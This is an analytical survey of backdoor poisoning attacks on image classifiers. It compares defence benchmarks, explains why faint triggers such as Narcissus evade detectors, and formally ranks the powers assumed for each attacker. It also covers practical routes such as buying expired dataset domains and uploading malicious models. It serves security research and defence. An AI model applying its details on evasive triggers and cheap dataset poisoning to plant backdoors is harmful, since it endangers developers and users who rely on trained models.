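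These detectors use only the finished model. A developer who has the training set could still look for the 50 wrong labels, though Tsipras and colleagues' screening test had twice as many to find. The mixed-label attack is therefore most dangerous to someone who receives a trained model without its training data.

### How well do defences remove backdoors?

Most defences have been tested against only the easiest kinds of attack. In a November 2025 review of 183 defence papers, Abad and colleagues found that tests mainly used visible triggers and wrong labels, and that BadNets and blending were the most common attacks. Only about 58 percent of the defences considered an attacker who knows about the defence and adapts to it.

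Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, using BadNets, Blended, WaNet, *Narcissus* and AdvDoor attacks. The table gives some of their CIFAR-100 results, averaged over attacks and networks. The accuracy column shows how each defence affects a model that has not been attacked.

| Defence | When it acts | Clean accuracy, no attack | Attack success, 0.5% poisoned | Attack success, 20% poisoned |
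|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | Before training | 12.6% | 8.3% | 68.3% |
| Spectral signatures | During training | 69.1% | 41.4% | 95.3% |
| PDB | During training | 71.6% | 34.3% | 20.7% |
| Trap and Replace | During training | 55.3% | 26.7% | 17.5% |
| NAD | After training | 68.3% | 32.0% | 25.0% |

The spectral signatures defence did worst at the highest poisoning rate, probably because it assumes that the poisoned images in a class are the outliers. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so relabelling 20 percent of the training set as one class adds about 10,000 poisoned images to it and makes the clean images the outliers.

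The averages also hide large differences between triggers. NAD and PDB cut the success rate of localised or added patterns to 1 percent or less and kept clean accuracy at 60 to 70 percent. *Narcissus* was much harder to remove without losing accuracy. The defences that suppressed it most reduced clean accuracy to single digits, and the best compromise, Trap and Replace, left a success rate of about 22 percent and clean accuracy of about 53 percent. *Narcissus* also evaded the three detectors that Abad and colleagues tried, including Neural Cleanse, although these detectors caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks.

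On the full 1,000-class ImageNet task, only Metasift worked. It reduced the success of BadNets, Blended and WaNet to below 1 percent and kept an average clean accuracy of about 71 percent. But it left CIFAR-100 models that had no backdoor nearly useless. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with its default settings. Careful tuning might give better results, though a developer who does not know which attack to expect would have trouble choosing better settings.

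The ImageNet result does not cover clean-label attacks. Even poisoning a whole ImageNet class would alter only about 0.1 percent of the training set, less than the lowest rate tested, so Abad and colleagues could not include *Narcissus* at a comparable rate. Neither their benchmark nor Yang and colleagues' includes a label-only attack, and it is unclear how well current defences find or remove those backdoors.

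### Are invisible triggers also harder for programs to find?

Some of the faintest triggers are the easiest for software to detect. Yang and colleagues' chessboard trigger changes each pixel value by 3 levels out of 255, and their one-pixel trigger changes a single pixel by 75. On CIFAR-10, four of the five existing detectors found both every time. PT-RED looks for classes that a very small added pattern can make the classifier predict, so this kind of detector can find a faint trigger more easily than a visible one. PT-RED never found the backdoor planted with the visible BadNets patch.

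Other faint triggers do escape detection. BppAttack's colour rounding was the hardest attack to detect in the CIFAR-10 table, and WaNet's slight warping got past several detectors. Neither adds a fixed pattern to the image, so detectors that search for such a pattern are poorly suited to them. A subtle trigger can also produce a weaker signal in feature space. Guo and colleagues report that activation clustering separates poisoned from clean images poorly when the trigger is a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

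Tran and colleagues' results suggest that poisoned images can be hard to remove partly because the model hasn't learned the trigger well. They put a grey pixel, hard to see by eye, on pictures of planes and labelled them as birds. With 250 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 74 percent of the time, and spectral signatures left 57 of them in the dataset. With 500 poisoned images and an equally faint trigger, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time, and the method left only 7.

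A visible trigger can also be hard to detect. Most detectors missed Input-Aware's plainly visible patterns more often than the faint chessboard. Abad and colleagues describe the same mismatch in feature space. WaNet's nearly invisible warp leaves a clear trace in the features, while a newer version of the blending attack leaves little trace there despite being visible in the image. They also mention Grond, an attack that is hard to detect in the image, the features and the model's weights. Only 9 of the 183 papers they reviewed measured how well the tested attacks were hidden.

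## Has the attacker assumed in this research become weaker?

To test the claim in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* that attackers face ever tighter restrictions, "weaker" needs an exact meaning. Let $P(A)$ be the set of everything that attacker $A$ can change or find out. Then

$$A \text{ is weaker than } B \quad\text{if}\quad P(A) \subsetneq P(B).$$

This means $B$ has all of $A$'s powers and at least one more. The rule also covers amounts and knowledge, since an attacker who may poison 75 images may stop at 25, and one who knows the model's architecture can ignore that knowledge.

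Under this definition, a stronger attacker can carry out any attack that works for a weaker one, and a defence that stops everything the stronger attacker can do also stops the weaker one. If each attacker has a power that the other lacks, neither is weaker. Ranking them would require deciding, for example, that control over labels matters more than control over images, and that depends on which of the two a particular developer leaves unguarded.

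### Seven attackers compared

The table shows what seven attackers can do. Sample numbers come from the main tests, and percentages are shares of the whole training set.

| Attack | Control of training | Images | Labels | Poisoned samples | Knowledge | Changes at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, Gu and colleagues, August 2017 | Full, except the architecture | Any change | Any | No limit (10–50% on digits) | Architecture and training set | Any trigger, such as a sticker |
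| Blended, Chen and colleagues, December 2017 | None | Adds images with a faint pattern | Any, on added images | 5–115 (up to 0.02%) | Neither the model nor the training set | Stronger pattern over the whole image |
| Label-consistent, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019 | None | Supplies altered images of the target class | Correct | 75–300 (0.15–0.6%) | Architecture, training procedure, similar data | Corner pattern, which may be fully visible |
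| WaNet, Nguyen and Tran, 2021 | Full | Slight warp | Any | No limit (30%) | Everything | The same slight warp |
| *Narcissus*, 2022 | None | Faint pattern on target-class images | Correct | 25 (0.05%) | Target-class examples, the general task, public images | The same pattern at triple strength |
| Label-only, *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, March 2024 | None | None | Any, on existing images | 2,500 (5%) | Every training image, but not the model | Small change to one corner, or none |
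| *Checkerboard*, 2026 | None | Faint pattern on target-class images | Correct | 20 (0.04%) | That the task uses photographs, then the complete target class | The same pattern over the whole image |

### Which attackers are weaker than which?

The change from BadNets to the blending attack supports the argument that the assumed attacker has become weaker. Gu and colleagues let their attacker change the training procedure, write the weights by hand and add any images with any labels. Chen and colleagues let theirs add only a few labelled images. Their attacker also edits the whole test image, which does not happen in the BadNets experiments. But the BadNets definition allows a trigger to be any property of the input, so the blending attacker has no power that the BadNets attacker lacks.

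The other four attackers who don't control training are also weaker than the BadNets attacker, for the same reason. But the argument is that each attacker is weaker than the one before, and this pattern is harder to find among the later attacks.

The step from invisible triggers to correct labels made the attacker neither strictly weaker nor strictly stronger. The label-consistent attacker gives up wrong labels, which the blending attacker can use freely. But Tsipras and colleagues assume by default that the label-consistent attacker has "full knowledge of the model architecture and training procedure", while the blending attacker knows neither. The label-consistent attacker also poisons a share of the training set at least seven times as large. Even the less informed attacker in the label-consistent paper's appendix needs labelled pictures of all the developer's classes to train a surrogate,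 whereas the blending attacker only has to know the target person and have some photographs of faces.

Clean-label and label-only attackers are incomparable too. If we look only at what they can do to the training data, the sequence forks:

$$\{\text{images},\ \text{labels}\} \supsetneq \{\text{images}\}, \qquad \{\text{images},\ \text{labels}\} \supsetneq \{\text{labels}\}.$$

An attacker with only one of these powers is weaker than an attacker with both, but two attackers who each have a different one can't be ranked this way. The March 2024 paper describes its last step more carefully than it describes the trend, since it proposes to "modify the restrictions" on the attacker and does not say that it tightens them. Its attacker cannot add samples or change their order during training, but can read the whole training set and poisons 100 times as many samples as *Narcissus*.

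The argument is better supported within the clean-label family. The *Narcissus* attacker knows less than the label-consistent attacker, poisons fewer images, and gains no new power. This attacker is therefore weaker, but mostly in knowledge, which the argument's four steps leave out.

It is less clear whether *Checkerboard* or *Narcissus* assumes the weaker attacker. The *Checkerboard* attacker needs no surrogate, no public images and no stronger trigger at test time, but can choose which images to poison from the complete target class. The *Narcissus* attacker is a contributor who may control only part of the data. This difference in access may not matter much, because an attacker who wants to place 20 poisoned images does not obviously need to choose from 5,000.

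A single scale would hide these trade-offs. Abad and colleagues place threat models on a spectrum from full access to minimal interaction, which is convenient for grouping experiments. But placing the blending and label-consistent attackers on it would require deciding how much knowledge of the model is equivalent to being able to use wrong labels. Abbasi and colleagues avoid this problem by describing threats along "multiple, often orthogonal, axes".

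### The order in time

Assumed attackers have not become steadily weaker. The largest reduction in their powers came just four months after BadNets, when Chen and colleagues published an attack that assumed no control of training, no knowledge of the model and no access to the developer's data. None of the later attackers in the table knows less about the model and the training set.

Starting with BadNets also makes the trend look more regular than it was. According to Gu and colleagues, earlier poisoning research typically assumed an attacker who could influence only a fixed share of the training data and could not change the training algorithm. They considered this sensible for models that are cheap to train, because few people would outsource that training. Users of deep networks often do outsource it because of the expense, so Gu and colleagues gave their attacker more power. They describe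 this attacker as "more powerful" than the one in an earlier study of poisoning in collaborative training. A history that began a few years earlier would therefore start with the assumed attacker becoming stronger.

In 2021, Nguyen and Tran's WaNet again assumed that the attacker trains the model, and that customers "deploy as-is" what they receive. Nguyen and Tran set aside every defence that inspects the training data, because the victim never sees it. Their attacker has all the powers of the blending attacker from 2017 and many more. The WaNet attacker may even be stronger than the BadNets attacker, who had to use the customer's architecture and could not count on the customer leaving the model unchanged.

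*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* misses this partly because it treats all invisible attacks as assuming the same access. It says the attacker can only make imperceptible changes to the training images and choose their labels, and it mentions steganography and image quantization as techniques. But two attacks that use these techniques made the trigger fainter without assuming less access. The attacker who hid text in the lowest bits of an image also retrained the model, and BppAttack, which uses quantization, assumes full control of training.

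Papers from 2026 still assume strong attackers. In one scenario in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, a customer has clean data but pays someone else to train the model, and that trainer plants the backdoor. This is essentially the scenario BadNets described nearly nine years earlier. In another, the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset on a popular website, with full control over its images and labels.

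*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) considers a newer kind of supplier, who publishes the tests that developers use to compare their models. Developers want high scores, so they may train on data that seems likely to raise them. The paper distinguishes attackers who control only the training data, only the test data, or both. The attacker who controls both is stronger than the other two, who can't be ranked against each other, as with the clean-label and label-only attackers.

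### Powers assumed and powers needed

An attack may need much less access than its threat model allows. Tsipras and colleagues showed this for BadNets with their 75-image version, and Gu and colleagues themselves write in the BadNets paper that they "primarily use training set poisoning".

BadNets and the blending attack require nearly the same attacker powers. Both add images that carry a trigger and a wrong label, and neither requires knowledge of the model's architecture. Between August and December 2017, the assumed attacker lost control of training, but the basic attack had never depended on it. Chen and colleagues' contribution was to show how few samples an attacker without that control needed, even with a faint pattern.

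WaNet is also less of a return to a strong attacker than it appears when judged by what its method needs, because the method requires only altered training data, not control of training. A data supplier would still have to alter 30 percent of the training set, far more than any other attacker in the table who does not control training.

Papers still often assume an attacker with more access than the attack needs. For example, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* includes an attacker who runs the training, but states that its attack requires no change to the training procedure, the loss function or the architecture.

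Some attacks, such as the "black-box" label-only attack and the data-independent trigger of *Checkerboard*, need more than their descriptions suggest. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no access to the training set, but they took the attacker's and the developer's face images from the same collection of aligned video frames, so both sets had the same format and preparation. A stranger might not have such similar pictures, though an employee of the company might well have them.

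A clean-label attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only images, and a label-only attacker can do so by changing only labels. A developer who guards one therefore has to guard the other as well.

### Limits and self-restraint

Some attackers are unable to make certain changes to the data, while others could make them but refrain to avoid notice. The contributor of face photographs in *Narcissus* cannot alter other people's pictures, and the labeller in the March 2024 paper cannot alter the company's pictures. These limits come from the attacker's position and remain even if nobody inspects the data.

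In the threat model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attacker produces "a limited number of arbitrary samples", each consisting of an image and a label, and so can use wrong labels. The paper adds keeping the labels correct as a separate goal because mislabelled images would raise suspicion.

The comparison with the blending attack depends on whether self-restraint counts as a loss of power. If it does, neither attacker is strictly weaker than the other. If only real limits count, both can add a small number of images with any labels, but the label-consistent attacker also knows the architecture and training procedure. The 2017 blending attacker is then the weaker of the two, so the paper that *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* credits with the first clean-label backdoor assumed a stronger attacker than the earlier blending paper did.

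*Checkerboard* likewise lists correct labels under the attacker's goals, as part of stealth, and describes the attacker's capabilities separately. NIST's taxonomy instead treats the inability to choose labels as a limit on capability. Both can be right, depending on who assigns the labels. The attacker can't choose them if the developer labels the pictures after receiving them, but an attacker who supplies both pictures and labels can keep the labels correct to avoid detection.

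Being able to mislabel images is still useful to an attacker willing to risk discovery, because reviewers do not find every mislabelled image. In the screening test by Tsipras and colleagues, about 80 of 100 mislabelled images were not among the 300 most suspicious ones. The main change with clean-label attacks was in the assumed defender, who now looks at the data, and the attacker adapted to that.

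Attackers also tend to drop restrictions they adopted for stealth when their images are less likely to be reviewed. *Narcissus* triples the strength of its trigger at test time, on the grounds that test images get less review than training images because they often arrive online and need an immediate answer. Its attacker could have used the stronger pattern in training too, but a reviewer would have been more likely to notice it. The labeller's 5 percent limit is also mostly self-imposed.

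### What can be said for the argument

The best reply is that the argument concerns only which changes to the training data an attacker may make, along one line of work, and not knowledge, sample numbers or test-time access. Within that scope, it largely holds. A BadNets attacker may make any change. An attacker with an invisible trigger may make faint changes to images and any change to labels. A clean-label attacker may make only the faint changes to images. Each of these sets of changes contains the next, whether the attacker can't make the other changes or avoids them out of caution.

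The fourth attacker may change only labels, and so is more restricted than the invisible-trigger attacker, who may also make faint changes to images. The label-only attacker therefore branches from the invisible-trigger attacker, as the clean-label attacker does, instead of continuing the earlier line.

WaNet is also consistent with a version of the argument that considers the least powerful attacker shown to succeed, rather than the attacker assumed in the latest paper. A new attack that needs control of training does not stop older data-only attacks from working. By this measure, the return of strong attackers in 2021 is irrelevant, and the research has steadily added to the people a developer should worry about.

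This version is sound, but it shows less than it seems to. Published attacks stay on the list unless a defence defeats them, so its growth is no evidence of a trend in what researchers assume. No attacker on the list is the weakest in every respect, so a developer has to consider all of them. The blending attacker knows least about the model and training set, the *Checkerboard* attacker poisons the fewest CIFAR-10 images in the table and keeps their labels correct, and the label-only attacker never alters an image.

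### Which powers can attackers get in practice?

A weaker attacker is not necessarily more common. Someone who uploads a backdoored model has complete control of its training and needs nobody's permission, whereas someone who wants to change labels at a company that takes its own photographs first has to get a job at its labelling firm. The table matches some ways of gaining access with the attackers that researchers assume.

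| How the attacker gains access | What the attacker can change | Closest assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads a trained model or trains one for a customer | Everything until delivery | BadNets, WaNet |
| Publishes a dataset | Its images and labels | BadNets without control of training |
| Works on a company's data team | A few images and their labels | Blended |
| Contributes photographs | Some images of one class | *Narcissus* |
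| Buys a web address listed in a dataset | The image at that address, but not its label | None of the seven |
| Works for a labelling firm | Labels | Label-only |

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked people who work with AI what outsiders could reach. They received 271 replies between April and July 2023, 70 of them incomplete. Some of their results were:

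| Answer | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot reach the training data | 71.6% |
| Outsiders can reach the training data | 6.6% |
| Outsiders can reach the training data and submit test inputs | 4.7% |
| Outsiders can submit test inputs | 39.5% |
| The model itself is publicly available | 7.7% |
| The participant fine-tunes models made by others | 48.1% |

On these figures, about ten times as many participants were exposed to someone else's model as to an outsider who could both reach their training data and submit test inputs. The strongest attacker in the research may therefore have more potential victims than the weaker attackers who supply data. Fine-tuning does offer some protection, since the traffic-sign backdoor in the BadNets experiments weakened when its victims retrained the network.

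The survey probably understates how exposed training data is. A company may keep its finished dataset private and still collect the pictures from the internet. Among participants whose training data was closed to outsiders, 10 percent took more than three quarters of it from public sources, and 47.1 percent took none. The survey also counted people within an organisation, including employees and clients, separately from outsiders, so the 4.7 percent leaves out the dishonest employee whom Chen and colleagues had in mind. The participants worked with many kinds of AI, so the results for image classifiers alone could differ.

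Grosse and colleagues also compared the amount of data that attackers alter in research with the amount their participants took from public sources. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers from an earlier survey, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 percent of the training data, and in the other 12, the attacker altered less than 10 percent. At most 10.7 percent of participants took between 10 and 30 percent of their data from public sources. Most took either much more or much less. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, and call for more work on attacks that alter very little data.

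Even these comparisons overstate the attacker's access, because nobody controls all the public data a company collects. An attack that poisons 0.05 percent of a dataset is more realistic than one that poisons 5 percent, regardless of the labels. By that standard, the drop in the number of poisoned samples from BadNets to *Narcissus* and *Checkerboard* matters more than the order of the families, and the label-only attack in the March 2024 paper is a step backwards.

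#### Buying a share of a dataset

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way for an attacker to control some of the images in public datasets. Many large datasets are only lists of web addresses with a label or caption for each, so everyone who uses one downloads the images again. If a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the listed addresses.

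For 60 dollars, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images. Most such collections train models that connect pictures with text, but three of the datasets in the study consist of faces labelled with names, which is closer to the training data of the classifiers in backdoor research. With 1,000 dollars, an attacker could have bought at least 0.17 percent of VGG Face, 0.32 percent of PubFig and 0.61 percent of FaceScrub. The *Narcissus* attack succeeded with 0.024 percent of a smaller set of PubFig photographs, but its poisoned images all had to show the target person, so a buyer would have to choose a target whose pictures are for sale.

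Carlini and colleagues assume that this attacker cannot change the labels, because the dataset's list fixes them. But the attacker can replace a picture completely, so an address listed as a photograph of one person can deliver a photograph of someone else wearing the trigger. The image is then mislabelled, even though nobody changed a label. The usual division between attackers who control labels and those who do not depends on the picture staying the same after someone labels it.

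Carlini and colleagues simulated this method. They found captions in LAION-400M that already matched the class they wanted and replaced the corresponding images in their own copy. With 1,000 replacements, or 0.00025 percent of the dataset, the trained model gave the attacker's answer for a chosen image 60 percent of the time. This was targeted poisoning of particular images, with no reusable trigger, so the result shows that the access is useful but does not give a success rate for backdoors.

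They also bought some of the expired domains to see whether people still downloaded the datasets. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They served no pictures to anyone. When they looked for signs that somebody had already used the method, they found one suspicious domain in a dataset of 3 million images. Its new owner was showing advertisements. A similar search of LAION-400M found nothing malicious.

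A dataset's publisher can prevent the attack by including a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, for each image. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted such checks after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The hashes only help if people check them, and nearly all the download programs that others wrote for FaceScrub and PubFig ignored the hashes those datasets already had. The check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly, such as when a website resizes them. Datasets that everyone downloads as one fixed file are not open to this attack.

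#### Uploading a model

BadNets surveyed how people obtained pre-trained models and concluded that an attacker could often substitute a backdoored one. Recent scans of Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish models, have found attackers using this kind of access, though not for backdoors.

*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) tested 77,974 models from Hugging Face and flagged 23, or about 3 in 10,000. Manual checks confirmed that all 23 were malicious. Some ran commands on the user's computer, and others opened a connection that let an attacker control it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four more samples of real malware. Hugging Face removed one of these models within two days of the report. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) describes a scan of all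 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. The scan found five malicious models, which users had downloaded 2,428 times.

All of this malware is harmful code or instructions in the model's files. Düzgün's examples were in files for language models, and in the largest campaign the attacker uploaded the hidden program first and added the means of unpacking it later. A backdoor learned in training only changes the weights, so a scan for suspicious commands or connections would not detect it. The scans show that attackers can publish models and get people to download them, but not how many image classifiers on the site have backdoors.

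#### Changing the labels

There is less evidence about dishonest labellers. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* describes outsourced labelling, which makes such an attacker plausible but does not show how often a labeller could change 5 percent of the labels unnoticed or would see enough of the dataset to rank its images. Grosse and colleagues distinguish two levels of access, but do not separate labelling contractors from other outsiders.

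An attacker can also gain control of labels when a company labels its data in-house. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2017 that companies typically had their own teams to collect and label data, and that one dishonest member would be enough for their attack. Such a person could supply both the image and the label. A real labeller resembles the blending attacker if the company's software lets labellers upload or replace pictures, and the label-only attacker if it does not.

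#### Getting the trigger to the model

Most backdoor attackers need both access to the training data and a way to get a triggered picture to the finished model. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that screens online advertisements for inappropriate images. The attack fails if the attacker cannot alter the training data or cannot submit an advertisement with the trigger. The paper also describes a route to the training data that requires no access to the benign samples. This fits the blending attacker, who adds samples without seeing the rest.

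In this example, anyone can submit a picture by buying an advertisement, and can edit the image file first. A trigger pattern that covers the whole picture, such as those in the blending attack and *Checkerboard*, would therefore be practical. A face-recognition camera at an office door takes its own pictures, so the same attacker would need a trigger that works on a real object, such as a pair of glasses.
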